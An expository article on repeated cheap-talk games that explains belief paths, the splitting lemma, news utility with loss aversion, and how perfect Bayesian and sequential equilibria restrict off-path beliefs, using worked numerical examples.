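# Building equilibria of repeated strategic communication: belief paths, off-path beliefs and the one-shot deviation principle

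## The game: a sender who speaks more than once

Strategic communication is the branch of game theory that studies what people can tell one another when the speaker might gain by misleading the listener. The basic model has a sender, who knows a fact called the state, and a receiver, who does not know it and begins with a prior, which is a probability for each possible state. The sender chooses a message, the receiver revises his probabilities, and his new beliefs (or the actions he takes because of them) matter to both players. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analysed the version that became standard, in which the sender speaks once.

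Many real senders speak more than once. Executives issue a series of earnings forecasts, and leaders of organisations keep updating their teams. With several periods of talk, the sender has too many possible strategies for an analyst to compare one by one. The analyst can instead write down what the receiver believes after every possible sequence of messages, look for message probabilities that would produce those beliefs, and then check that the sender never gains by changing a single message. The definitions behind this procedure are easiest to see in a game with only one message, so we begin there.

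### Talk that costs nothing

Cheap talk means messages that cost nothing to send, that nobody can verify, and that the sender is free to use in any state. They affect payoffs only through the receiver's reaction, but that can be enough to make them informative, as an example in *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) shows. A firm must put a new employee, Sally, in a demanding job or an undemanding one. She knows whether her ability is high or low, and the firm thinks the two equally likely. If she is happier in the job that suits her ability, and the firm also wants her there, she can state her ability and the firm can believe her. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, she would claim high ability in both cases, and the firm would learn nothing from the claim.

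Farrell and Rabin also describe the sender as having preferences over the receiver's beliefs, a description that carries over to longer games. In the first version, Sally wants the firm to think she has high ability only if she does, while in the second she wants it to think so regardless. In the theory, it doesn't matter which words she uses as long as the firm understands the code, so she could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low.

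Crawford and Sobel studied the case in which the sender's and receiver's interests partly align. The state is a number on a scale, and in equilibrium the sender reports only which interval contains it. This vagueness keeps her honest because she can exaggerate only by naming another interval, which would mislead the receiver by more than she wants.

These games always have an equilibrium in which talk conveys nothing, called a babbling equilibrium. If the receiver ignores every message, the sender may as well choose messages without regard to the state, and if she does that, he is right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin think babbling is an absurd prediction for the first version of Sally's story, where two people who share a language and an interest would surely communicate, but it satisfies the formal definition of equilibrium. Since an equilibrium always exists, the analyst's task is to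 find one in which messages change the receiver's beliefs.

The sender also cannot commit to a rule in advance. Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, contrasts this with Bayesian persuasion, a model in which the sender publicly commits to a rule linking states to messages before she learns the state. Commitment makes more outcomes possible, because without it the sender must find it worthwhile to follow her rule in every state, once she knows the truth.

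### Histories, strategies and beliefs

When the sender speaks repeatedly, she chooses each message after a history, which consists of the sequence of messages so far and any other public events. Her strategy specifies, for every history and state, the probability that she sends each message next.

"Every history" includes those that the sender's own strategy rules out. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Extensive Games and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium*, illustrate this with a game in which player 1 chooses A or B. B ends the game. After A, player 2 moves, and player 1 may then have to choose between E and F. By the formal definition player 1 has four strategies, because even a strategy that starts with B must specify E or F, although one would expect only three plans (B, A followed by E, and A followed by F). They concede that a strategy in this sense is not what anyone would ordinarily call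 a plan of action, and suggest reading the extra choices as the other players' beliefs about what player 1 would do if he departed from his plan.

The surplus entries matter because an equilibrium can depend on them. In another of their examples, one person proposes a division of two apples and the other accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, neither gets anything. Suppose the second person's strategy is to reject anything less than both apples, and the proposer's is to offer both. The proposer would get nothing whatever he offered, and the second person already gets both apples, so neither can do better by changing strategy alone. The pair of strategies is therefore a Nash equilibrium. But it depends on a threat to reject one apple each, which the second person would not want to carry out if that offer came. To exclude such cases, theorists require each strategy to be optimal after every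 history, including those that never occur.

The receiver's side of the game consists of a belief map, a rule that assigns a belief to every history. With two states, good (G) and bad (B), a belief is one number, the probability of G. Wherever possible it comes from Bayes' rule. Let p be the receiver's current belief, and suppose that the sender sends a certain message with probability s(G) in the good state and s(B) in the bad one. After that message his belief is

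p · s(G) / [ p · s(G) + (1 − p) · s(B) ].

If p is 1/2 and the sender always sends the message in G and sends it half the time in B, the belief rises to 2/3. The formula is undefined when the sender never uses the message in any state the receiver still thinks possible, because the denominator is zero. The belief map still needs an entry for that case, so the analyst has to supply one.

A perfect Bayesian equilibrium consists of a strategy for the sender and a belief map for the receiver that satisfy two conditions. First, after every history and in each state, the strategy maximises the sender's expected payoff from that point on, given the belief map. Second, the receiver's beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. If the receiver also takes actions, those must be optimal given his beliefs.

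### What more periods change

Extra rounds of talk can matter even when the receiver acts only once, at the end, and has no information of his own, so that the sender could apparently put everything into one message. Wolitzky goes through an example due to Vijay Krishna and John Morgan. The state is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The receiver wants his action to equal the state, the sender wants it 0.1 higher, and each player's loss is the squared distance between the action and the one that player wants. If the sender speaks once, in the best equilibrium the receiver learns only whether the state is above or below 0.3.

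Krishna and Morgan let the sender speak twice, with a public lottery in between. She first reports whether the state is above or below 0.2. If it is above, then with probability 5/9 she can also report whether it is above 0.4. Both players do better than in the best one-message equilibrium. A sender who sees exactly 0.2 would like the receiver to choose 0.3, and reporting "above" may lead to that. But with probability 4/9 she cannot speak again, and the receiver chooses 0.6, the middle of the range from 0.2 to 1. The value of reporting "above" therefore depends on what can happen next, and these odds make her exactly indifferent between the two reports.

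Every repeated game of this kind has that dependence, in both directions. The sender's best message today depends on how the receiver will interpret her messages tomorrow. His interpretation tomorrow depends on what he believes after today, and therefore on the strategy that the analyst is still trying to find. Even if the sender uses a message the same way each time, its effect can change. The message in the Bayes example is always sent in G and half the time in B. Sending it twice raises the receiver's belief in G from 1/2 to 2/3 and then to 4/5, a smaller step the second time. If he is already certain of the state, the message does not change his belief.

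The number of probabilities in the sender's strategy grows quickly with the number of speaking periods. With two possible messages and two speaking periods, the sender chooses at three histories (before any message, and after each possible first message) in each of two states, so the strategy has six probabilities. With ten speaking periods it has 2,046, and most of them may be for histories that are never reached.

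### A sender who means well

*Dynamic Information Design with Diminishing Sensitivity Over News* (Duraj and He, 2019) presents a small repeated game in which these difficulties arise. The published version, *Dynamic information preference and communication with diminishing sensitivity over news* (Duraj and He, 2024), keeps the two-state game but renames the states A and B.

The game runs from period 0 to period T, where T is at least 2. The sender learns in period 0 whether the state is G or B, and she sends one message in each period from 1 to T − 1. In period T the receiver learns the state, whatever she has told him, and consumes a prize worth 1 in G and 0 in B. Neither player can change the prize. The messages can affect only the path his belief takes from the prior to its final value of 1 or 0.

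The path of the receiver's belief matters because he has news utility, a payoff from changes in his belief. If his belief moves from π(t − 1) to π(t) in period t, he gets μ(π(t) − π(t − 1)), where μ is an increasing function with μ(0) = 0. His total payoff is the undiscounted sum of these terms over periods 1 to T. The sender is benevolent, meaning that her payoff is the same sum. But she values a given sequence of messages differently in the two states, because she knows where his belief will end up.

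Duraj and He give μ two properties from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people respond to gains and losses. Diminishing sensitivity means that each further bit of news in the same direction adds less, so μ is concave for gains and convex for losses. Loss aversion means that bad news hurts at least as much as equally large good news pleases. One such μ is √x for a gain of x and −λ√|x| for a loss, where λ measures the strength of loss aversion. With λ = 3, two gains of 1/4 in separate periods are worth 0.5 each, or 1 in total, while a single gain of 1/2 is worth only about 0.71. Two separate losses of 1/4 are worth −3 in total, which is worse than the roughly −2.12 from a single loss of 1/2. This receiver would therefore like good news in instalments and bad news all at once. Duraj and He describe a student waiting to hear from a summer programme that emails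 successful applicants at some point during one week. Every silent day is a small disappointment, so he sets a filter to hold back the programme's emails until the week is over.

Even a sender who shares the receiver's payoff has trouble being believed. The reason is easiest to see without loss aversion, at λ = 1. Suppose the state is B, the receiver's belief is 1/2, and one message remains before he learns the truth. Telling him now gives a payoff of −√0.5, about −0.71. If some other message would raise his belief to 3/4, sending it gives 0.5 now and −√0.75, about −0.87, in the next period, for a total of about −0.37. The sender therefore prefers to give him false hope. But then she would send the hopeful message every time the state is B, so it could not raise his belief. Duraj and He prove that when μ treats gains and losses symmetrically and has diminishing sensitivity, every equilibrium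 gives the babbling payoff, however many periods there are. Enough loss aversion restores some credibility by making the later disappointment more painful. With the square-root function, a prior of 1/2 and T = 2, an equilibrium that beats babbling appears once λ exceeds 1 + √2, about 2.41.

Duraj and He also describe an ordinary game with the same equilibria, in which no one's payoff depends directly on beliefs. In each period the receiver picks a number a between 0 and 1 and loses the square of its distance from the truth, counting G as 1 and B as 0. If his belief is p, his expected loss is p(1 − a)² + (1 − p)a². The derivative with respect to a is 2(a − p), so his best action in each period is a = p. The sender receives μ applied to the change in the receiver's action from one period to the next. This game has an open conflict of interest, because the receiver wants only to be accurate,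 while the sender wants the receiver's action to rise in steps that give a high payoff and, if it has to fall, to fall in the way that reduces the sender's payoff least.

### An example with two messages

This example uses T = 3, a prior of 1/2, and the square-root function with λ = 3. The sender has two messages, g and b, and speaks in periods 1 and 2. In state G, her first message is g. In state B, it is g with probability 0.28 and b otherwise, so by Bayes' rule g raises the belief in G from 1/2 to 25/32 (about 0.78). Her second message is babbling, chosen by a fair coin toss in both states.

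| Messages so far | Next message in G | Next message in B | Receiver's belief in G |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | g | g with probability 0.28, b with probability 0.72 | 1/2 |
| g | coin toss | coin toss | 25/32 |
| b | coin toss | coin toss | 0 |
| g, then g or b | none | none | 25/32 |
| b, then g or b | none | none | 0 |

The table contains a complete strategy and a complete belief map. One entry covers a situation that never arises. A sender in state G never opens with b, but her strategy still includes a coin toss for the period after she has done so. Duraj and He require a belief that has reached 0 or 1 to stay there until period T, which explains the zeros in the last row.

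In state G, the receiver's belief rises from 1/2 to 25/32, stays there for a period, and ends at 1. His news utility is √(9/32) + √(7/32), or almost 1, compared with 0.71 if the sender babbled in both periods. In state B, his belief usually drops to 0 at once. Otherwise, it stays at 25/32 for two periods before he learns the truth. The sender is willing to randomize between g and b in state B because both give her the same payoff.

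## Belief paths and the message probabilities behind them

In the two-message example, the sender's probability of sending g in the bad state, 0.28, determined the receiver's belief after g. An analyst looking for an equilibrium usually starts with the belief instead. She decides that g should raise it to 25/32 and then solves for how often the sender must send g in the bad state. This order is easier because the message probabilities affect payoffs only through the beliefs they produce.

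### From a strategy to its belief paths

A strategy and a prior determine every belief path that can occur and how likely each one is. The example has three paths. One occurs in state G, and the other two occur in state B with probabilities 0.28 and 0.72. The example has more message sequences than paths because the coin toss in period 2 changes the message without changing the belief.

The receiver's news utility is the same for any two message sequences that share a belief path, so the analyst can merge messages that lead to the same belief. Duraj and He prove that, in their two-state game, the players can use just two messages, g and b, to reach any equilibrium payoff that they can reach with a larger finite set of messages.

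### Beliefs average to the prior

Bayes' rule limits the paths that an analyst can ask for. Let the current belief in G be p, and let s(m|G) and s(m|B) be the probabilities of message m in the two states. The total probability of m is w(m) = p · s(m|G) + (1 − p) · s(m|B), and the belief after it is q(m) = p · s(m|G) / w(m). Weight each new belief by the probability of its message and add:

Σ w(m) · q(m) = Σ p · s(m|G) = p,

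because the probabilities of the messages in state G sum to 1. The expected belief after the message equals the belief before it. A process with this property is called a martingale. The argument applies after every on-path history, so the average belief at any later date is still the prior. In the example, g has total probability 0.64, and 0.64 × 25/32 + 0.36 × 0 = 0.5.

This average covers both states. The sender knows which state holds, and from her position the belief does drift. Bayes' rule gives s(m|G) = w(m) · q(m) / p, so the average new belief in state G is Σ w(m) · q(m)² / p. Write V for the variance of the new belief. The mean of its square is p² + V, which gives

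average belief in G = p + V/p,

average belief in B = p − V/(1 − p).

The second line follows from the first because the two averages, weighted by p and 1 − p, must sum to p. Any message that moves beliefs makes V positive, so on average the belief rises in G and falls in B. In the example, V is 0.1406, and the average belief goes from 0.5 to 0.781 in G and to 0.219 in B.

Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, prove the same result for any finite number of states. The expected belief in the true state never falls, and it stays the same only if the signal is uninformative. None of the many colleagues they asked in economics and statistics had known the result, although I. J. Good had published a stronger version in 1965 and credited it to Alan Turing.

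A single observation can still mislead. In their example, Alice thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a die is loaded to show five on a fifth of throws. If it is loaded, she sees another number four times out of five, and her belief that it is loaded then falls to about 0.096. A five raises her belief enough to bring the average after one throw to 0.10064.

These averages assume that the sender follows her strategy. A sender in state B could instead send g every time, which would put the belief at 25/32 with certainty. Bayes' rule does not determine whether she wants to do so.

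### From a path back to a strategy

Suppose the analyst wants g to raise the belief from p to q, and wants b to reveal the bad state. The sender must then always send g in G, since any use of b there would keep the belief after b above 0. Let x be the probability that she sends g in B. Bayes' rule requires

q = p / [ p + (1 − p) · x ],

and solving for x gives

x = p(1 − q) / [ q(1 − p) ].

With p = 1/2 and q = 25/32, this is (7/32)/(25/32) = 7/25, the 0.28 in the example. Duraj and He use the same equation to build their equilibria.

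The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds of G at belief p are p/(1 − p), and x is the old odds divided by the new odds. The belief does not move if x is 1, and q must be 1 if x is 0. A sender who wants to leave the receiver hopeful but unsure in the good state therefore has to mislead him some of the time in the bad state.

Duraj and He point out that this rules out announcing a bad state at once and, in a good state, raising the belief in equal steps over many periods. Diminishing sensitivity might make that plan attractive, but a receiver who knows the plan and hears no bad news in period 1 concludes that the state is good. His belief jumps to 1, and no good news remains for later.

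The formula also limits the probability with which the sender in state B can raise the belief from p to q or higher. Any message that does so has a probability in B of at most x times its probability in G. The probabilities of these messages in G sum to at most 1, so their total probability in B is at most x, however many messages she has. The same bound holds over several periods if we count each whole history as one message.

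For a longer path, the analyst applies the formula one step at a time. For example, Duraj and He obtain the beliefs 1/3, 0.375, 0.4375, 0.531, 0.672 and 0.883 from a condition on the sender's incentives with quadratic news utility. In state G, the sender sends g in every period. In state B, she sends g with probability x until she first sends b, after which the belief drops to 0 and stays there.

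| Belief before | Belief after g | x | Probability in B of g every time so far | Average belief in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.333 | 0.375 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.313 |
| 0.375 | 0.4375 | 0.771 | 0.643 | 0.281 |
| 0.4375 | 0.531 | 0.686 | 0.441 | 0.234 |
| 0.531 | 0.672 | 0.553 | 0.244 | 0.164 |
| 0.672 | 0.883 | 0.272 | 0.066 | 0.059 |

The fourth column is the running product of the x's. Each x is a ratio of successive odds, so the intermediate odds cancel, leaving the starting odds of 1/2 divided by the final odds of about 7.53, which is 0.066. A single message that took the belief from 1/3 to 0.883 would need the same probability. Adding steps in between changes how the receiver experiences the news, but not how often the sender in state B gets him to 0.883.

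Honesty also increases along the path. In B, the probability of b, given that it has not yet come, rises from 17 percent at the first message to 73 percent at the last. Because fewer and fewer bad-state histories reach the later messages without b, the probability, measured from the start, that b first comes at any particular message stays between about 17 and 20 percent.

### Splitting a belief

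The formula for x covers the case in which one message reveals the bad state. The splitting lemma gives the general result. If a set of beliefs, weighted by given probabilities, averages to the prior, then some message rule produces exactly those beliefs with those probabilities. Forges (2019), in *Games with incomplete information*, traces the lemma's use in game theory to reports that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler wrote between 1966 and 1968 at the initiative of the US Disarmament Agency. They were studying how a player reveals secret information by acting on it. *Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions* (2023) also credits David Blackwell's work of 1951.

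The proof writes down the rule. Let the desired beliefs be q(1), …, q(n), with probabilities w(1), …, w(n) that average them to p. Assign one message to each belief, and send message i with probability

w(i) · q(i) / p in state G, and w(i) · (1 − q(i)) / (1 − p) in state B.

The probabilities in each state sum to 1 because the beliefs average to p. By Bayes' rule, the belief after message i is w(i) · q(i) / w(i) = q(i). For example, to split a belief of 1/2 evenly into 3/4 and 1/4, the sender uses the first message with probability 3/4 in G and 1/4 in B. By splitting the resulting beliefs again in each later period, the analyst can build any tree of beliefs in which each belief is the average of those that follow it. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) states that some signal produces a given distribution of beliefs if and only if those beliefs average to the prior.

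Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, call such distributions Bayes plausible and use the lemma to find the best rule for a sender who can commit to one. In their leading example, a prosecutor and a judge both think that a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and the judge convicts if her belief in guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor chooses an investigation and must by law report its findings in full. The prosecutor's best choice moves the judge's belief from 0.3 to 0.5 with probability 0.6, and to 0 with probability 0.4. By the formula for x, this requires an investigation that points to guilt for 3/7 of innocent defendants. The judge convicts 60 percent of the time, even though she knows how the investigation works.

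### Why a feasible path may not be an equilibrium

Without the legal requirement to report honestly, this rule no longer works. A prosecutor who can announce any result will always announce guilt, just as Sally claims high ability when she wants the demanding job regardless of her ability. The judge's belief therefore stays at 0.3, and she acquits. The split into beliefs of 0.5 and 0 still averages to the prior, but the prosecutor cannot produce it by talk alone.

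Forges gives two further conditions that apply to cheap talk but not to a sender who can commit. If the sender uses two messages with positive probability in some state, both must give her the same expected payoff, since otherwise she would drop the worse one. A message she does not use in that state must not give her a higher expected payoff.

In the running example with λ = 3, 25/32 is the only target that raises the belief and leaves the sender indifferent between g and b in state B. Sending b in that state gives her −3√0.5, or about −2.12, and sending g gives √(9/32) − 3√(25/32), which is exactly the same. In state G she strictly prefers g, which gives her almost 1, while b gives −3√0.5 + 1, about −1.12. A target of 0.6 needs x = 2/3, and g in state B then gives √0.1 − 3√0.6, about −2.01. The sender would always choose g, so g could not raise the belief at all. A target of 0.9 needs x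 = 1/9, and g in state B then gives about −2.21. The sender would never choose g in that state, so g would prove that the state is good and the belief would go to 1 instead of 0.9. (Full revelation is itself an equilibrium here.)

Indifference makes the sender willing to mix, but gives her no reason to choose 0.28 over any other probability. The equilibrium uses 0.28 because it is the only probability that makes the receiver's belief of 25/32 correct. The sender's payoffs therefore determine the belief, which in turn determines her probabilities.

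The best path under commitment can fail the same test. For λ = 1.5, a prior of 1/2 and T = 5, Duraj and He compute that a committed sender would raise the belief that the state is G to 0.556, 0.626, 0.715 and then 0.834 before the state is revealed. Before the last message in state B, the belief is 0.715, and the formula requires the sender to send g about half the time. But b gives her −1.5√0.715, about −1.27, while g gives √0.119 − 1.5√0.834, about −1.02. Without commitment she would send g every time, so the path cannot be sustained at its last step, and the earlier steps that depend on it fail too.

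### When both sides speak

So far, only the sender has sent messages. In *Long Cheap Talk*, Aumann and Hart (2003) study two players, one better informed than the other, who can both talk for as long as they like before they act. They show that long conversations can achieve more than a single message and characterise all the equilibrium payoffs.

The receiver has no information about the state to share, but he can help generate chance events through a jointly controlled lottery. Both players announce a or b at the same time, each choosing by a fair coin toss. If the announcements match, the result is heads; otherwise, it is tails. Neither player can bias the result alone, because the other's toss keeps the odds even. Such a lottery can replace the public lottery in Krishna and Morgan's example, so the players need no outside device.

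As Forges explains, the equilibria in this theory combine two kinds of step. In a signalling step, the informed player reveals something, so the belief may change, but the indifference condition requires her expected payoff in each state to be the same whichever message she sends. In a lottery step, the belief stays fixed and the payoffs may change. Aumann and Hart track the belief and the payoffs together as a dimartingale, which is a martingale where every step leaves either the belief or the informed player's vector of payoffs unchanged. The process must end where the players can stop talking and act on their current beliefs.

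Forges and Koessler (2006), in *Long Persuasion Games*, give an example of how a lottery helps. An expert knows which of two equally likely states holds, and her first message is meant to move the decision-maker's belief in the first state to either 3/4 or 1/4. If he acted immediately, message a would give her a payoff of 4 in the first state and 5 in the second, while message b would give her 3 in either. She would therefore always send a, and his belief would stay at 1/2. To prevent this, the two hold a jointly controlled lottery after a. On heads, he acts immediately. On tails, she proves the true state to him, and he chooses an action that gives her 2 in the first state and 1 in the second. The lottery lowers her expected payoff from a to (4 + 2)/2 = 3 in the first state and (5 + 1)/2 = 3 in the second. Since b also gives her 3, she is willing to mix between the messages with the probabilities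 the split requires.

The example depends on her ability to prove the state, which cheap talk does not allow. Forges and Koessler show that without proof, conversation of any length conveys no information in this game. In other games, cheap talk with a lottery between two signals benefits the informed player in every state. Forges found games in which the players can reach some payoffs only if their conversation has no deadline set in advance, although it always ends after finitely many rounds. In one of these games, an employer talks with a job candidate who alone knows her taste for varied tasks.

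Extra rounds don't help if the sender wants the same reaction whatever she knows. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) studies two players who exchange free messages before choosing whether to cooperate. Every type of sender strictly prefers conversations that make the receiver more likely to cooperate. All types would therefore send any message that raised that likelihood, so every stationary equilibrium is babbling for any finite number of rounds.

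## On-path and off-path histories, and what may be believed off the path

A babbling sender can toss a coin to choose each message, or she can send the same message every time. The receiver learns nothing either way. But if she always sends the same message, Bayes' rule does not determine what he should believe when he hears a different one.

### Which histories can occur

In the running example, the sender babbles in period 2. The probability of a history in a given state is the product of the probabilities of its messages in that state. If the sender babbles by tossing a fair coin between g and b, the history g followed by b has probability 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 in state G and 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.14 in state B. The table compares the coin toss with a sender who always says b in period 2.

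| Messages | Coin toss: in G | Coin toss: in B | Always b: in G | Always b: in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g, g | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| g, b | 0.5 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.28 |
| b, g | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| b, b | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.72 |

A history is on-path if it has positive probability in at least one state that the prior allows; otherwise it is off-path. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) applies the same test to a single message, which is off-path if no type of sender ever uses it. With the coin toss, all four histories are on-path. If the sender always says b, then (g, g) and (b, g) are off-path, although the belief paths and payoffs that occur are the same as with the coin toss.

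The sender never opens with b in state G, so the pair of state G and history b is unreachable. The history b is still on-path, because she opens with b 72 percent of the time in state B, and Bayes' rule sets the receiver's belief at 0. The sender's choice at the unreachable pair must also be optimal. Whatever she says next, the receiver's belief stays at 0 until he learns the truth. Her payoff is therefore 1 in every case, so the coin toss is as good as any other choice.

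Her payoff of −1.12 from opening with b in G includes that payoff of 1. If the strategy prescribed a bad choice at the unreachable pair, opening with b would look worse than it is, and that choice would work like the threat to reject one apple each.

### Deviations the receiver cannot detect

The receiver notices a deviation only if it produces an off-path history. A sender in B who says g every time, instead of 28 percent of the time, never produces one. A sender in G who opens with b produces one only in period 3, when the receiver learns that the state is G and can work out that she deviated, but by then the game is over. If he hears g and then learns that the state is B, he can't tell whether she deviated, because her strategy sometimes has her say g in B.

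After a deviation that he can't detect, the receiver updates as if the sender had followed her strategy, so the analyst can't choose the receiver's belief. Off-path beliefs can only deter deviations that he would notice. They can't sustain the committed sender's path for λ = 1.5, because at the last step of that path she would always send g in state B, and he couldn't detect this.

### Filling the gaps

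Suppose the sender always says b in period 2, and let q be the belief the analyst assigns to the off-path history (g, g). Before the second message, the belief is 25/32.

If q is above 25/32 but below 1, the sender in G will switch to g, because two pieces of good news are worth more than one. If q is 1, the sender in B will switch, since g gives her √(7/32) − 3, or about −2.53, while b gives −3√(25/32), about −2.65. If q is below 25/32, she has no reason to switch in either state. In G the extra disappointment outweighs the larger gain afterwards, and in B the same total loss arrives in two parts, or in one part if q is 0. Any belief from 0 to 25/32 therefore supports the equilibrium, and no higher belief does. (At (b, g) the receiver was already certain of B, and Duraj and He's rule keeps his belief at 0.)

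The simplest choice is 25/32, which treats the unexpected g as another way of saying b. The same idea removes off-path message histories from any finite cheap-talk game. If the sender never uses a message after some history, the players can treat it as a synonym for one that she does use. She then splits the used message's probability between the two, in the same proportion in every state. Both messages lead to the same belief under Bayes' rule, and nobody's incentives change. Duraj and He have their babbling sender mix evenly over all messages, which has this effect. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) uses the name "Bayes-defined region" for the set of strategies that leave no signal off-path. The receiver's beliefs are unique in this region.

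Synonyms don't work when messages have different costs. Lecture notes from Ohio State University, *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, illustrate this with Michael Spence's model of education. A worker's productivity is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and only she knows which. Employers pay her a wage equal to her expected productivity. Getting e units of education costs her e divided by her productivity and doesn't make her more productive.

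Suppose both types choose the same amount of education e and earn 1.5. Employers believe that anyone who chooses a different amount has productivity 1, so they would pay her 1. The less productive worker's best deviation is to get no education, so she is willing to choose e if 1.5 − e is at least 1. The more productive worker has lower costs, so she is willing too. Every amount from 0 to 0.5 is therefore an equilibrium, and each relies on a belief that is never tested because no worker deviates.

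### Restrictions on surprised receivers

Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium requires optimal choices after every history, but it applies Bayes' rule only on the path and allows any belief off the path. Bonanno (2010), in *AGM-consistency and perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Part I*, points out that such an equilibrium may not even be subgame-perfect, because its strategies may fail to form a Nash equilibrium in some part of the game that could be played as a game on its own.

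The more common requirement is to use Bayes' rule "whenever possible", but *A Formal Definition of Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium for Extensive Games* shows that this phrase is unclear in some games. One plausible reading is that updating resumes after a surprise. Suppose an unexpected message leaves the receiver believing that G has probability 0.4, and the sender's strategy is then to say g always in G and half the time in B. If the receiver hears g next, his belief should rise to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.3), or about 0.57, even though the whole history has probability zero. Watson (2025), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, calls a version of this requirement minimal consistency, and checking one deviation at a time depends on it.

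Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole proposed stricter conditions in 1991, for games in which everyone sees all the actions and the players' private facts, or types, are independent. Beliefs about a player's type may change only in response to that player's own actions. If an executive and an auditor each know a separate fact, an unexpected statement from the executive should not affect what the receiver thinks the auditor knows. Manea (2010), in *14.126 Game Theory*, lists this condition as "not signaling what you don't know", along with the condition that two players who observe the same events hold the same belief about a third. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) adds, as a further consequence, that even an unexpected action must not lead anyone to think that the other players' types are correlated.

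In the running example, only one player has private information, so the conditions about several players have no effect, and only the condition about resumed updating could have one.

### Small mistakes

In *Sequential Equilibria*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) required beliefs at every information set, which is a set of situations that a player can't tell apart when it is her turn to move. To restrict those beliefs, they supposed that players make small mistakes, or trembles, that give every action positive probability. Every history can then occur, and Bayes' rule determines every belief. A belief map is consistent with a strategy if it is the limit of these beliefs along some sequence in which the mistakes shrink to zero.

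At the history (g, g), trembles turn out to rule out nothing. Suppose the sender means to say b in period 2, but says g by mistake with probability ε in B and αε in G. The belief after (g, g) is

25α / (25α + 7),

whatever the size of ε. If she makes the mistake equally often in both states, α is 1 and the belief stays at 25/32. If α is 7/25, it falls to 1/2. By choosing α, the analyst can get any belief strictly between 0 and 1, and he can approach 0 or 1 by making mistakes in one state much rarer than in the other. The footnotes of *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* contain a related fact: with one sender and one message, every perfect Bayesian equilibrium is also a sequential equilibrium, the name for an equilibrium whose beliefs pass Kreps and Wilson's test.

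Trembles matter more when the player who errs lacks information. As Manea explains, a player who can't distinguish two situations must be equally likely to err in both, so her error reveals nothing about which one she is in. Trembles also matter when receivers have information of their own. *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (2026) studies a buyer or seller who must interpret an unexpected price, and requires the same sequence of trembles whatever private signal that person has. Otherwise, he could attribute the same price to different kinds of mistake depending on his signal.

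Critics often object that the method assumes this shared explanation. Manea asks why players should agree on a theory of something that was never supposed to happen, and replies that equilibrium analysis already assumes they agree about one another's strategies.

Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, showed that Kreps and Wilson were wrong to claim that a player could always justify consistent beliefs by a single conjecture about the others' strategies. In the counterexample, chance decides whether players move in the order 1, 2, 3 or 3, 2, 1, and the players don't know which. In equilibrium the first mover always quits. If player 2 gets to move anyway, he must think it possible that player 1 deviated and also possible that player 3 did. But a conjecture in which both of them deviate conflicts with his assumption that whoever moves after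 him will follow the equilibrium strategy.

### A designer who does not know the state

Watson gives an example where the choice of condition changes the prediction. The state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a designer chooses an experiment without knowing the state. The receiver sees both the experiment and its result. Action 0 gives him a payoff of 0. Action 1 gives him 1 in state 1 and −2 in state 0, so he is willing to take it if he believes the probability of state 1 is at least 2/3. The designer always wants action 1.

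The standard analysis resembles Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor example. The designer picks an experiment that always reports 1 in state 1 and reports 1 half the time in state 0. A report of 1 moves the receiver's belief to 2/3, where he is indifferent, and he takes action 1. If he refused, the designer could persuade him with a slightly more accurate experiment. She gets the action she wants 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent under a perfectly accurate experiment.

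Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium also permits the designer to choose the perfectly accurate experiment. Suppose she switches to the other experiment and the report is 1. This history is off-path, so the analyst may assume the receiver becomes certain that the state is 0. He then takes action 0, and the designer gains nothing by switching. But the report is evidence for state 1, and her choice of experiment can't be evidence about the state because she didn't know it when she switched.

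Trembles exclude this belief, since the designer must err equally often in both states. But Kreps and Wilson defined consistency only for finite games, and the designer has infinitely many experiments. Fudenberg and Tirole also stated their conditions for a class of games that doesn't include this one.

Watson's own condition, plain consistency, separates the receiver's beliefs about the designer's choice from his beliefs about nature. We can imagine that nature draws the state and runs every possible experiment at the start. The receiver then learns that the designer chose this experiment and that nature's result for it was 1. He had given the designer's choice probability zero, so he can't apply Bayes' rule to it. He can still apply the rule to nature's result, and plain consistency requires him to. His belief in state 1 is again 2/3, and in every equilibrium the designer chooses the experiment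 that reports 1 half the time in state 0.

Suppose a player regards x and y as independent, and then learns that x is in a set X and y is in a set Y. If he had given X positive probability, his new belief about x is his old belief conditional on X, even if he had given Y probability zero.

| Condition | Belief after a surprise | The designer's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium | Anything | May be the accurate experiment |
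| Minimal consistency | Anything at first, then Bayes' rule from the new belief | May be the accurate experiment |
| Fudenberg and Tirole | Depends on the deviating player's own actions | Outside the class of games covered |
| Plain consistency | Bayes' rule for each part where it works | The experiment with a false report half the time in state 0 |
| Kreps and Wilson | A limit of beliefs under trembles | Close to the same experiment, in a finite version |

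If the designer has a private clue about the state, her deviation may reveal that clue but nothing more. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) adds a similar restriction for a sender who can disclose evidence. If the evidence rules out a state, the receiver must rule it out too, even when he didn't expect to see the evidence.

Economists often leave these assumptions unstated. Watson looked at ten articles on games of this type from the five leading general economics journals in 2022 and 2023. One did not formally define the version of perfect Bayesian equilibrium it used, and seven did not analyse a fully specified game. He says a 1996 article of his own also did not analyse a fully specified game.

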